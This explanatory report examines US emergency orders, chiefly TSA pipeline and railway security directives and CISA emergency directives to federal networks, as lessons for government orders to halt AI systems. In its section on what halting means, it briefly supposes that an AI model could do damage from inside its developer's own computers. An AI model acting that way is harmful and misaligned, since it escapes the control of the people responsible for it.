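# Emergency Government Orders to Halt AI Systems: Lessons from Pipeline and Federal Network Directives

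## What an emergency order is and how it differs from ordinary regulation

An emergency order is a legally binding instruction that a government agency puts into force at once, without the public notice, consultation or hearing that the law normally requires first. In the United States, two agencies within the Department of Homeland Security have such powers over computer security. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for airport screening, can issue security directives to pipeline and railway operators. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue emergency directives to civilian federal agencies about those agencies' own systems.

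In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a different power, its control over exports, against the AI developer Anthropic, and the company switched off its two most advanced models. Bloomberg Government, in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), called the order unprecedented. A halt order, in the broad sense, is any government order that stops a company or agency from training, running, releasing or using an AI system, in whole or in part. Very few such orders have been issued, so the older pipeline and network orders are worth studying.

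### The ordinary path

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the default procedure for making regulations. An agency that wants to bind the public first publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, describing the rule and citing the legal authority for it. Anyone may then submit written data, views or arguments, which the agency must consider. Next, the agency publishes a final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose. It must normally wait at least thirty days before the rule takes effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025). People who object can go to court. Lawyers call this procedure notice and comment. It gives the public a say, gives companies fair warning, and lets the agency find its mistakes before they bind anyone.

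Ordinary regulation is slow. TSA has been trying to write permanent cybersecurity rules for pipelines, railways and buses since 2022, when it published an advance notice. It issued the proposed rule on 7 November 2024 and took comments until 5 February 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), the rule was still unfinished as of 26 June 2026, although it would cover only about 293 operators.

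### The emergency path

TSA acted very differently in May 2021. On 8 May the Colonial Pipeline Company announced that it had stopped its pipeline because of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment. On 27 May TSA issued a binding directive to critical pipeline operators, which took effect at 12:01 a.m. the next day. The Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021) records that the review came afterwards. Emergency orders usually follow this sequence: an official finds that the matter cannot wait, the order binds immediately, and somebody else reviews it later.

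One way any agency can skip notice and comment is to find "good cause", meaning that the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Agencies often do this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that between 2003 and 2010 agencies published about 35% of major rules without proposing them first, and cited good cause for roughly 77% of those.

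Courts nonetheless read the exception narrowly and expect agencies to support their claims with facts. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal appeals court let the aviation regulator skip public comment on helicopter safety rules after seven fatal accidents in nine months. The same court twice rejected a claim that advance notice of new asylum rules would cause a surge at the border, because the government had too little evidence. Courts have also held that an agency's own delay of six to eight months undercuts its claim of urgency, though the Supreme Court accepted two months of preparation for a COVID-19 rule.

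Congress can also write an emergency power into a particular agency's statute, and such a power can be much broader. TSA's law applies whenever the agency's Administrator determines that a directive "must be issued immediately in order to protect transportation security". The Administrator must then issue it without notice or comment, regardless of other laws. In *Grand Trunk Corporation v. Transportation Security Administration*, decided in August 2025, the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit held that a cyber threat lasting for years could qualify as an emergency, rejecting two railway companies' argument that an emergency must be sudden and definite, like a fire or a flood.

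When an agency acts first and takes comments later, the review tends to be weaker. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, has warned that comments on a rule already in force are less likely to change the agency's basic choices, and that some of the rule's effects may be impossible to reverse. Agencies often use an interim final rule, which is binding on publication but invites comments for a later, improved version. The Government Accountability Office found that agencies never responded to comments on about a third of major interim rules. A count by the American Action Forum, a policy institute, found that agencies failed to issue the improved version 69% of the time under President Obama and 82% of the time in President Trump's first term. Designers of an emergency power that relies on later review should probably assume that the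 review will not happen unless something forces it.

### Five features of an emergency order

The main things to know about an emergency order are who may issue it, what that official must find first, whom it binds, how long it lasts, and who reviews it. Two orders serve as examples. The first is the Transportation Security Administration's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01* (2021), issued after the Colonial Pipeline attack. The second is CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1*, added on 31 January 2024 to an emergency directive from earlier that month. It required agencies to disconnect two network products made by the software company Ivanti because intruders were using flaws in them to break into networks.

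| Feature | Pipeline security directive, May 2021 | Emergency directive on Ivanti products, as supplemented January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may issue it | The TSA Administrator, without prior approval from the Secretary of Homeland Security | The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Director of CISA |
| Finding | Transportation security requires a directive immediately | A known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or incident poses a substantial threat to an agency's information security |
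| Whom it binds | Operators of pipelines and liquefied natural gas facilities that TSA has notified are critical | Civilian federal agencies running the products, but not military, intelligence or other national security systems |
| How long it lasts | 90 days unless an oversight board ratifies it; this one had a stated expiry date of 28 May 2022 | Until CISA determines that every affected agency has finished the required work, or ends the direction another way |
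| Who reviews it | The oversight board, and a federal appeals court if an affected party petitions | No ratifying board; the Secretary reports to Congress each year |

An emergency order lapses after a fixed period unless a second body ratifies, or approves, it. For TSA, that body is the Transportation Security Oversight Board, which ratified the pipeline directive on 3 July 2021, thirty-seven days after TSA issued it. The board consists of the heads of several cabinet departments, or people they designate, and a representative of the National Security Council. Its chairman was the Deputy Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes TSA. Because the board's members belong to the same administration as TSA, they may catch a careless order but are a poor safeguard against one that the whole administration wants.

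The statute itself, rather than a board, limits CISA's power. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*, the Secretary must state a directive's reasons and duration, use the least intrusive means possible in the circumstances, and keep the directive in force for the shortest practicable period. The Secretary must also set procedures in advance, including thresholds for using the power and notice to third parties whom a directive might affect. For standing security requirements, CISA has a slower instrument, the binding operational directive, which the U.S. Code's *Definitions* describes as a compulsory direction to an agency to safeguard federal information and systems.

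Due process is the constitutional guarantee that the government will not take away life, liberty or property without fair procedure, which usually means notice and a chance to respond. That procedure can come before the government acts (pre-deprivation process) or afterwards (post-deprivation process). Much of the legal argument about emergency orders is over which of the two a company should get.

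A stay is a court order that suspends a government action while judges decide whether it is legal. A preliminary injunction forbids someone, including the government, from doing something until the case is over. Both matter more than usual for emergency orders, which can end before a court reaches a final judgment. Commerce's controls on Anthropic's two models lasted eighteen days, going by the company's notice of 30 June, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted.

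Judicial deference is a court's willingness to accept an agency's judgement instead of substituting its own. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges decide for themselves what a statute means, but they still review only whether an agency's factual findings and policy choices were reasonable and reasonably explained. They tend to apply this test less strictly in national security cases.

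### What "halting an AI system" can mean

The core of a modern AI model is its weights, a very large collection of numbers computed in a process called training. After training, an ordinary program uses the weights to turn a question into an answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the program and suitable computers can run the model.

Most customers of companies like Anthropic and OpenAI never hold a copy of the model's weights. They send requests over the internet to a data centre, where the model runs, and receive its answers. The company can therefore cut off all its customers without touching anything they own. It cannot cut off people who run copies of weights that it has published for download or that somebody has stolen.

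In June 2026, Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers to be sure of complying with a US government order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the order as suspending access for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general public shutdown. A cut-off of this sort leaves the model weights intact.

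Stopping training is a different act and affects different people. Customers may notice nothing, because models already on sale keep running. The best recent example was voluntary. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company made this decision after a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The pause was only partial. TechSpot described it as covering reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, on the latest models that OpenAI intended to deploy. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. An order that said only "stop training" would leave lawyers and engineers arguing over which work it covered.

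The government can also remove a model from its own systems without restricting anyone else's use of it. Congress took this approach with TikTok in December 2022, when the No TikTok on Government Devices Act gave the White House budget office sixty days to write standards for removing the app from federal devices. The public could still use the app. Under a similar order, an AI developer would lose the government as a customer, possibly a very large one, and perhaps some of the government's contractors as well.

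Preventing release applies to a model that the public does not yet have. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in 2026 because, TechSpot reported, the company judged the model's cybersecurity capabilities to be "critical". That too was OpenAI's own decision. A government order against release would not by itself stop the developer from training the model further or letting its own staff use it. Such an order may be enough if the fear is that customers will misuse the model, but it would not address the danger of the model doing damage from inside the company's own computers.

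### Where the pipeline and network comparison strains

The week-long shutdown of Colonial's 5,500 miles of pipeline was the company's own decision. TSA's directive required operators to name a cybersecurity coordinator within seven days, to report security incidents within twelve hours of identifying them, and to compare their practices with TSA's guidelines and report any gaps within thirty days. These were new legal duties in a field where TSA had previously only made recommendations (National Security Archive, 2021). Operators could carry them out while fuel kept flowing, and could propose an alternative to any duty they could not manage. The directive was meant to keep a service running, whereas a halt order stops one, and a mistaken halt order does far more harm than requiring an unnecessary coordinator.

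CISA's Ivanti direction comes closer in substance because it required agencies to disconnect working equipment within about two days. It also set out the steps for bringing each device back into service, which any sensible halt order would need to do. But it applied only to federal agencies. Ivanti received no order to stop selling the products, and private companies could keep using them. When one part of the government tells another to disconnect a device, nobody loses a business, and most of the due process questions a company would raise don't apply.

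CISA's power extends to systems that contractors run on an agency's behalf, so its orders also affect companies that sell to the government. In February 2026, for example, the federal programme that vets cloud services passed on a CISA demand in FedRAMP's *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026), which gave every cloud provider in its marketplace two days to act and report back. But this power is limited to the government's own data and contracts, and CISA has no authority over what a cloud company or an AI developer offers to other customers.

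TSA can impose requirements directly on private companies, and a court upheld that power in *Grand Trunk Corporation v. Transportation Security Administration*. But the requirements in that case were measures such as software patches, continuous monitoring and separation between networks, so the judges did not have to consider an order to stop trains.

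## Security directives to pipelines: issue, renewal, enforcement and challenge

### How the power works

TSA's emergency power comes from section 114(l)(2) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, which the court quoted in full in *Grand Trunk Corporation v. Transportation Security Administration*. If the Administrator finds that a directive must be issued immediately, TSA can issue it without public comment, the Secretary's approval, or the cost-benefit analysis that executive orders otherwise require. Congress did not list the kinds of threat that qualify or set a standard of proof.

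According to Sherman's (2024) testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office, *TSA Is Taking Steps to Enhance Cybersecurity, but Additional Actions Are Needed*, the law gives the Transportation Security Oversight Board thirty days to ratify or disapprove a directive. The Board is therefore supposed to vote well before the directive's first 90 days run out. A ratified directive can then run for up to a year, because a 2016 statute requires TSA to review and update its directives annually. To continue the requirements, TSA normally issues a new version and the process starts again.

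The Board has seven members, from the departments of Homeland Security, Transportation, Justice, Defense and the Treasury, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the National Security Council. The Department of Energy has no seat, even though the Board reviews orders to gas and oil pipelines. But according to the Department of Homeland Security, Energy reviewed the first pipeline directive during ratification and concurred with it.

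Ratification applies only to orders that TSA issues under this power. TSA issued an aviation order, EA 23-01, under a separate regulation for emergency changes to the security programmes of airports and airlines. DHS's *Recommendation Regarding Emergency Action in Aviation* explains in a footnote that this order needed no Board vote to stay in force. A legislature that wants a second body to check emergency orders therefore has to look at every emergency power the agency holds, because otherwise the agency can use one that the check doesn't cover.

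### The two directives of 2021

TSA issued its first pipeline directive on 27 May 2021 and a second on 19 July. The second took effect on 26 July, and the Board ratified it on 17 August. Both directives were therefore issued and ratified within 101 days of Colonial's announcement of the shutdown. Neither directive required operators to stop pumping, though the Department of Transportation has the power to order this for safety purposes.

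The May directive mostly required companies to provide information. They had to report incidents to CISA within twelve hours, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) defined an incident very broadly. The definition included events that only potentially put a computer system at risk, and events whose cause the company was still investigating. "Unauthorized access" could mean an employee using a shared password against company policy, with no ill intent. A company could send a first report with whatever it knew and fill in the rest later. These rules were a sensible way to get early warning, but a good share of the reports would probably concern nothing serious. In May 2022, TSA extended the limit to twenty-four hours to match its requirements for other kinds of transport.

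Operators had to confirm by email that they had received the directive, pass it to senior management at once, and brief everyone responsible for carrying it out. The cybersecurity coordinator had to be a US citizen eligible for a security clearance, so that officials could share classified warnings. An operator that could not carry out a measure had to tell TSA immediately. TSA could amend the directive in response to operators' comments, but sending a comment did not delay any requirement.

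Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines*, a law firm's note to clients, reported that TSA was considering further mandatory measures, but that nobody yet knew whether it would use ordinary rulemaking or another directive. TSA chose another directive, which regulated how companies ran their networks. The Department of Homeland Security summarised its three requirements: operators had to put in place specified protections against attack, based on federal guidelines and recent CISA alerts; write a plan for keeping the pipeline working during an intrusion; and have an outside party review the design of their computer networks every year.

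The Board met in person on 4 August to discuss the second directive and agreed unanimously that it should be in place. It ratified the directive thirteen days later without changes.

TSA published the May directive but kept most of the July one from the public for security reasons, according to PubKGroup's *TSA, GAO, DOT Officials Testify About Infrastructure Cybersecurity*, an account of a Senate hearing. A detailed list of required protections would reveal what some operators lacked. But secrecy also prevented outside engineers from pointing out mistakes in the measures, and TSA had already skipped the public comments that might have caught them.

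By January 2025 the secrecy had ended and every version of both directives was on TSA's website, as DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2025) notes. TSA marked the latest changes in bold in *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024). The companies' own plans, incident reports and compliance records are still "sensitive security information", a legal category that restricts who may see them. This seems better than the earlier secrecy, because the public can read what the directives require while the details of any one company's defences stay private.

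### The 2022 rewrite

The July 2021 directive was prescriptive, meaning it specified which measures operators had to take. TSA took feedback from operators while drafting both 2021 directives and acted on some of it. A prescriptive order is difficult to apply because pipelines differ. Colonial moves petrol and other refined products along the East Coast, while other operators move natural gas or run liquefied gas terminals, and the computers that control their pumps and valves vary in age and design. A measure that is routine on an office computer may be impractical on one that has to keep a valve working.

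On 21 July 2022 TSA replaced the list of measures with a set of results that each operator had to achieve. DHS called this a performance-based approach and said that operators could now choose the measures best suited to their own systems. For example, to stop an intruder in a company's email system from reaching the pipeline's controls, a prescriptive order might require a particular kind of barrier between the two networks, while a performance-based order requires that the intruder can't get across and lets the engineers decide how.

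Each operator now has to produce three documents:

- A Cybersecurity Implementation Plan describes the measures that the company will use and when it will have them in place. TSA must approve it, and the company must then carry it out.
- A Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan covers what staff will do during an attack. The company must hold an exercise every year to practise it, but does not need TSA's approval.
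- A Cybersecurity Assessment Plan explains how the company will test its own defences. The company updates it every year for TSA to approve, and reports the results of the tests.

The implementation plan largely determines what each operator is legally required to do. TSA (2026) explained in a filing to the White House budget office that the plan gives the agency and the company an agreed standard for inspections. In effect, every operator negotiates its own version of the order. This addresses the objection that one list can't fit every pipeline. It also makes the separate procedure for requesting alternative measures much less important, since the operator now proposes the measures itself.

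But the approach is slow. Three pipeline companies reported that plans submitted between 2021 and 2023 often went through several rounds of revision before TSA approved them. Companies had been unsure what TSA wanted and how much detail to give. TSA resolved this in one-to-one meetings, and by January 2026 all of the operators had approved plans. Three companies are a small sample, but the other operators probably did not find the process much easier. An outcome-based order may be binding from the first day, but the agency and the company can spend months working out what it requires. That delay is tolerable for network security, but not for an order to switch off a dangerous AI model immediately. The approach might still suit the conditions for switching the model back on.

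The three companies also helped TSA correct its estimates of the work involved. The agency raised its estimate for the assessment plan from 40 hours a year per operator to 160, and its estimate for keeping compliance records from 80 hours to 160. Under the new estimates, each operator spends about 800 hours a year on plans and records, at a cost of roughly $75,000. This excludes the security measures themselves, which presumably cost far more. The $75,000 is a small sum for companies of this size, but the directives had bound them for years before TSA corrected its estimates. An ordinary rulemaking would have given companies a chance to correct them before the requirements took effect.

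### Enforcement

TSA's pipeline directives apply to about 100 of the more than 2,200 US pipeline operators. Those operators carry 85% of the hazardous liquids and natural gas that move by pipeline, so TSA can cover most of the industry with a small number of inspections. It expects to carry out 100 compliance inspections a year, each taking two inspectors about three working days. In its filing, TSA puts the annual cost at about $834,000, nearly half of it for travel. These figures are planning estimates. The planned inspections are a large change from the voluntary programme that began in 2003, under which TSA visits 21 pipeline companies a year to discuss their security.

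TSA was not well prepared for the new job. Before the Colonial attack, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had found that TSA had no process for deciding when to update its pipeline guidelines and that its risk assessment method was out of date. GAO made ten recommendations. At the Senate hearing in 2021, according to PubKGroup, a GAO official testified that TSA had made considerable progress but still needed more staff.

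In September 2023, the Homeland Security inspector general published an audit of how TSA had followed up on the 2021 directives. The auditors thought the directives should make pipelines safer if operators carried them out, but found that TSA had not made sure every operator met the requirements on time. When an operator fell short, TSA used action plans and warning notices to get it to comply. HSToday reported that TSA could not easily tell the auditors which requirements of the second directive were still unresolved. TSA also had not tracked the operators' own assessments of whether their defences worked. The auditors blamed the lack of standard procedures and of a formal tracking system. Their three recommendations included creating such a system and completing the permanent rule.

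TSA issued its first order in nineteen days, but two years later it still had no reliable way of knowing who had complied. This is probably the most useful finding from the pipeline directives for anyone designing a new emergency power. Section 114(l)(2) speeds up writing an order, but not the slower work of hiring inspectors, keeping records and chasing companies that miss deadlines. Compliance with an order to halt an AI system may be easier to see from outside, at least when customers lose access to a model, but compliance with an order to stop training or internal use would be even harder to verify than it was for pipelines.

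Action plans and warning notices are fairly mild tools. For the proposed permanent rule, the Congressional Research Service lists civil penalties and refusal to approve a company's plan as the means of enforcement. Refusal only has force if it leads to further consequences, and TSA would presumably be very reluctant to shut down a major pipeline over a paperwork dispute. The same reluctance would apply to any company whose service the public depends on.

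There is little evidence on whether the directives have made pipelines harder to attack, as distinct from whether operators complied. In January 2024 GAO reported that TSA's directives did not align with leading practices for preventing ransomware, even though a ransomware attack had prompted them. GAO asked the Department of Homeland Security to find out how far the transport sector had adopted those practices. By November 2024, Sherman testified, the department had not done so. The testimony covered six GAO recommendations on transport cybersecurity, all of which the department and TSA had agreed with. The department or TSA had implemented one and partly addressed another, but the other four remained undone. One problem was that TSA had no measures of whether its efforts to protect internet-connected devices were working.

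### Renewal

Directives last about a year, so TSA has had to keep replacing them. The table lists the versions in the two pipeline series up to 2024. The dates come from DHS, with an obvious misprint corrected in the year the Board ratified version 01B. The "01" series covers reporting and coordinators, and the "02" series covers security measures.

| Version | Issued | Ratified | Days to ratify | Set to expire |
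|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 27 May 2021 | 3 July 2021 | 37 | 28 May 2022 |
| 02 | 19 July 2021 | 17 August 2021 | 29 | 26 July 2022 |
| 01A | 2 December 2021 | 29 December 2021 | 27 | 28 May 2022 |
| 02B | 17 December 2021 | 13 January 2022 | 27 | 26 July 2022 |
| 01B | 27 May 2022 | 24 June 2022 | 28 | 29 May 2023 |
| 02C | 21 July 2022 | 19 August 2022 | 29 | 27 July 2023 |
| 01C | 22 May 2023 | 21 June 2023 | 30 | 29 May 2024 |
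| 02D | 26 July 2023 | 24 August 2023 | 29 | 27 July 2024 |
| 01D | 29 May 2024 | 28 June 2024 | 30 | 29 May 2025 |
| 02E | 26 July 2024 | 23 August 2024 | 28 | 27 July 2025 |

Another version, 02A, took effect on 10 December 2021, and TSA replaced it a week later. The latest version TSA listed in its January 2026 filing is 02F, which took effect on 3 May 2025.

The Board ratified all ten directives in the table. It missed its thirty-day deadline only for the first, and the delay had no practical effect because that directive was valid for 90 days anyway. It ratified each of the others in 27 to 30 days. This regularity suggests that officials were working to the deadline, which is a reason to have one. It is harder to judge whether the Board was a real check. Its unbroken record of approval could mean that TSA wrote good directives, that TSA settled any disagreements before the Board met,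 or that the members did not review them closely. The notices describe what the Board considered but mention no changes that it asked for.

The public usually learned of ratification late. The Board ratified version 01C in June 2023, but DHS did not publish notice until 19 April 2024, in *Ratification of Security Directives* (2024), forty days before the directive was due to expire. Notice for 01D came more than six months after ratification. Since an unratified directive lapses after 90 days, an outsider reading the Federal Register could not have told whether the order was still in force for most of the year.

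In 2024 the Board also loosened its control. When it ratified 01D and 02E, it authorised TSA to extend both beyond their expiry dates without another vote. TSA could change only the expiry date, and had to determine that conditions justified the extension, document this and notify the Board. These conditions are reasonable for a short gap between versions, but the notice does not limit how long an extension may last, so an agency could use the authority to avoid a fresh review.

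### The railways' challenge

TSA extended its directives to railways at the end of 2021, and in October 2022 it issued one requiring detailed security measures. It covered railways with annual revenue of $900 million or more, railways carrying explosives, poisonous gases or similar cargo, and railways in a network the military relies on. Grand Trunk Corporation and Illinois Central Railroad Company, which do business as CN, challenged the 2024 version. TSA had estimated that its proposed permanent rule would cost the freight railways about $100 million a year, much of which they were already spending to comply with the directives.

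CN petitioned the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit directly, which a company can do within sixty days of TSA issuing an order. *Opening Brief for Petitioners* (Brown, Broggi and colleagues, 2024), filed on 27 November 2024, set out the company's main argument. The following month, *Brief of Amici Curiae South Carolina, Georgia, Idaho, Kansas, Louisiana, Montana* (Wilson and Hydrick, 2024) supported the railways on behalf of nine states. Two railway associations also filed a brief. According to Railway Age's *ASLRRA, AAR File Amicus Brief in Support of Railroads Suit Against TSA*, they accepted that TSA can act without inviting comment when security needs immediate protection, but argued that the agency had used this power to regulate the industry continuously for years and had excluded railways from the process.

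*7th Circ. Judges Ask TSA Who Gets To Define 'Emergency'* (Bott, 2025) reports that at the hearing on 16 January 2025 one of the judges questioned how much the court should defer to TSA's own definition of an emergency. The court ruled on 21 August 2025, about fifteen months after TSA issued the directive that CN had first challenged. TSA had replaced that directive in July 2024 with a corrected version, which expired in May 2025 while the case was pending. The court could rule on an order still in force only because TSA had issued another, identical in substance, and CN had filed a new petition against it.

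CN lost on every point. Its main argument was about the meaning of "emergency". The court began with the statute, in which Congress had left the decision to TSA and had not required the danger to be new. The judges added that American emergencies often last a long time, citing the three-year COVID-19 emergency and the one over Iran, which presidents have renewed every year since 1979. This second argument is less persuasive, because the Iran example shows that governments find it hard to give up emergency powers, which was roughly the railways' complaint.

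The court also noted that TSA had not relied on the same intelligence every year, and that the Board had repeatedly ratified the directives. It treated the Board's votes as evidence that the whole executive branch agreed, and wrote that seven senior officials from other agencies shared TSA's view, although one of the seven seats belongs to TSA's own department. The judges had no public record that the Board had ratified the May 2025 directive, whose 90 days had run out on 1 August, nearly three weeks before the ruling. The court presumed that the Board had ratified it, because neither side had raised the matter and earlier notices had appeared months late. That was probably correct, but it is strange to defer to an agency partly because of a safeguard without checking that anyone had applied it.

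CN's second argument concerned cost. A neighbouring paragraph of the statute requires the Administrator to consider whether the cost of a "regulation" is excessive compared with the security it brings. The emergency paragraph mentions both regulations and security directives, but the cost paragraph mentions only regulations, so the court concluded that Congress had left directives out on purpose. TSA can therefore impose a requirement by directive without considering whether its cost is excessive, which it would have to do if it imposed the same requirement by regulation.

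The railways also argued that TSA had no authority over their cybersecurity. The judges found that authority in a "mosaic" of provisions that make TSA responsible for security in all modes of transport and require it to assess threats, plan for them and oversee protective measures. None of these provisions mentions railway computers. CN also argued that the directives were arbitrary. The court disagreed because TSA had limited them to the most important railways and had adjusted them over time. TSA did not have to explain why it had skipped comments and a cost-benefit analysis, since the law required neither.

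The judges relied only on what TSA had put in the directives, which cited public intelligence assessments and joint warnings with allied governments. They said they did not use the classified material TSA had given them. This part of the ruling should encourage people who worry about secret evidence. An agency that explains an emergency order in public documents may not need classified material to defend it, at least when the public evidence is this plentiful.

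### Five years of emergency orders

By June 2026, TSA had issued more than twenty cybersecurity directives for pipelines and railways in addition to the original two, according to the Congressional Research Service. Critics say the directives amount to a permanent system of regulation without the procedure that such a system requires.

TSA replies that the threat persists. When it rewrote the second directive in July 2022, TSA (2022) said that the threat to pipelines had "evolved and intensified" in the fourteen months since the Colonial attack. The evidence for this is good. In February 2024 American agencies and their partners warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had broken into computer systems in transport, energy, water and communications and, they believed, was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. American intelligence assessments have also named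 Russia and Iran as threats to infrastructure. In 2024 the Board's reviewers also had a Homeland Security warning that attackers had begun to test malicious software written with AI.

However, a lasting threat does not explain why there was no time for comments. TSA knew a year in advance when each directive would expire. It could have published a draft renewal in the winter, taken comments for two months, and issued the new version in the summer before the old one expired. Sherman noted that, according to TSA's documents, the agency revised its directives with feedback from industry. This feedback can fix technical problems, as the 2022 rewrite shows, but it comes mainly from the companies that have to comply. Pipeline customers, independent security researchers and people living along the route had no comparable opportunity.

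TSA did propose a permanent rule in November 2024, which it described as building on the requirements it had imposed by directive since 2021 (TSA, 2024). The proposal closely resembles the directives. Pipeline operators would have to evaluate their cybersecurity every year, follow an implementation plan approved by TSA, test their defences under an assessment plan, and report incidents within twenty-four hours. The rule would cover 115 pipeline systems and add a requirement for a physical security coordinator. TSA put the cost at $2.14 billion over ten years for pipelines, railways and buses together. If TSA finishes the rule, the emergency orders will have settled most of its content. By the time the public could comment, the largest operators had already built their security programmes around the directives, and few would want to start again.

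The Seventh Circuit wrote that directives are probably not the right way to set up elaborate compliance programmes permanently, and it took the close of the comment period in February 2025 as a sign that a final cybersecurity rule was near. That assumption made the ruling easier to accept, because it suggested that the emergency orders were only needed until the rule arrived. Ten months after the decision, the rule was still unfinished. DHS's *2026 Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) lists three actions that TSA planned for the fiscal year ending in September 2026, on identity cards, drone flights and the vetting of transport workers. The cybersecurity rule is not among them. The Congressional Research Service suggested that the administration's orders to cut regulation could delay the rule further or narrow it.

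TSA has meanwhile prepared for the directives to continue. In January 2026 it asked for a three-year extension of its approval to collect the plans and records that the "02" series requires, according to PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* (2026).

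## Emergency directives to federal networks

### What CISA can order

TSA's pipeline directives gave companies months to agree on plans with their regulator. CISA's emergency directives to civilian agencies are blunter, and one required agencies to disconnect equipment as soon as they received the directive. The power to issue these directives comes from section 3553(h) of Title 44 of the U.S. Code, a provision Congress added in December 2015.

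The Secretary of Homeland Security must first find a substantial threat, a requirement that is not hard to meet. A threat to a single agency is enough, and the Secretary does not have to wait for proof of an attack. CISA can then require the agency's head to take "any lawful action" affecting how a system runs, which is broad enough to include switching it off. The main limits are that the action must not break another law and must serve to protect the system or reduce a threat to it.

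When a contractor runs the system, the order still goes to the head of the agency, who then has to get the contractor to act. After the SolarWinds attack of 2020, CISA made each agency responsible for listing its systems in outside companies' data centres and contacting those companies. The government had a quicker method by February 2026, when FedRAMP passed on CISA's order about Cisco networking equipment the evening it was issued, so that dozens of agencies would not have to ask the same cloud companies the same questions.

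The national security systems outside CISA's power include those used for codebreaking, weapons and military command. CISA also has no power over Congress or the courts, because the law covers only the executive branch. In 2020 CISA was tracking compliance at 99 civilian agencies, from the Treasury to the Commission of Fine Arts. A CISA order to stop using a dangerous AI model would not cover the military and intelligence systems where a failure might do the most harm.

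The statute also lets the Secretary use the government's own tools for detecting and blocking intrusions to protect an agency's systems if the Secretary decides that a directive probably won't produce a response in time. The threat must be imminent, and the Secretary must judge that it outweighs the harm that stepping in could cause. The Secretary must notify the agency beforehand and Congress within seven days, and cannot delegate the decision.

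### Deadlines measured in hours

The table compares four orders. CISA's directives show the date of issue but not the time, so the last column gives the shortest and longest time agencies could have had.

| Order | Required action | Deadline | Hours allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 13 December 2020 | Disconnect immediately and report | Noon, 14 December | 12 to 36 |
| Ivanti, 31 January 2024 | Disconnect | 11:59 p.m., 2 February | 48 to 72 |
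| Cisco firewalls, 25 September 2025 | Check for intruders and install updates | 11:59 p.m., 26 September | 24 to 48 |
| Cisco SD-WAN, 25 February 2026 | List affected systems | 11:59 p.m., 26 February | 24 to 48 |
| Cisco SD-WAN, 25 February 2026 | Install updates | 5 p.m., 27 February | 41 to 65 |

Many agencies monitored their networks with Orion, a SolarWinds program in which Russia's foreign intelligence service had hidden malicious code. CISA issued its order, *ED 21-01*, on a Sunday, when no repaired version was available and disconnecting Orion was the only known remedy. Agencies lost a monitoring tool when they had reason to think intruders were inside their networks, but CISA evidently thought this was less risky than leaving Orion connected.

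CISA began with milder measures for Ivanti products on 19 January 2024. Attackers found ways around these measures, and on 31 January CISA ordered agencies to disconnect the products. This is roughly how the statute's requirement to use the least intrusive means should work in practice, although the milder measures gave attackers more time. Agencies then had until 1 March to reset passwords and take other steps, assuming that intruders had stolen account details.

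The SD-WAN order concerned equipment that manages traffic between an organisation's sites. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive Over Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Flaws* reported that one flaw had the maximum severity score of 10 and could let an attacker gain administrative access without logging in. CISA issued the order while its parent department was shut down for lack of funding. CISA's acting director said the agency's security experts were working without pay (MeriTalk, 2026). Two weeks later CISA (2026) required further actions, including a report on sending system logs to CISA.

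Agencies that met these deadlines could do so because the orders were very specific. CISA named the products and versions, explained how to look for an intruder and supplied a reporting form. It still had to clarify what "disconnected" meant in the SolarWinds order. An agency that could copy a machine's memory for investigators, or was looking for a company to do it, had to leave the machine running but off the network, because switching off a computer can destroy evidence. Other agencies had to switch theirs off.

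### Narrowing the SolarWinds order and reconnecting

CISA's first SolarWinds order covered too many versions of the software. On 18 December, five days later, CISA published a shorter list of the versions that contained the malicious code. Some agencies had therefore disconnected harmless versions. Acting on the first day was worth these unnecessary disconnections, but only because CISA corrected the order quickly.

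Reconnecting took longer. On 6 January 2021 CISA set rules that depended on what each agency had found. If the malicious code had sent its first signals but the attackers had gone no further, the agency could rebuild the system after investigating fully and updating CISA. If there was evidence that they had gone further, the equipment had to stay off the network until the agency had consulted CISA.

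Any agency that wanted to run Orion again had to accept the remaining risk, block the software from the public internet, keep its logs for at least 180 days and install later updates within 48 hours. The National Security Agency (NSA) had examined the new version and confirmed that the malicious code was gone, but CISA warned that the attackers had probably learned enough about the software to find other weaknesses in it. The rules for reconnecting filled several pages and required the NSA's technical work, while the order to disconnect took a few paragraphs.

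CISA issued another supplement on 22 April 2021 for agencies where the attackers had gone further. It privately sent those agencies detailed instructions for finding and removing the intruders, which they had to carry out by noon on 16 July. The public learned of this supplement three weeks after CISA issued it.

CISA formally closed the SolarWinds directive in January 2026, together with nine others, according to HSToday. It had been open for just over five years, although the statute requires CISA to limit directives to "the shortest period practicable". The delay probably did little harm, because the urgent work was long finished. But the directive had no expiry date and no board had to renew it, so nothing forced CISA to decide sooner whether anyone still needed it.

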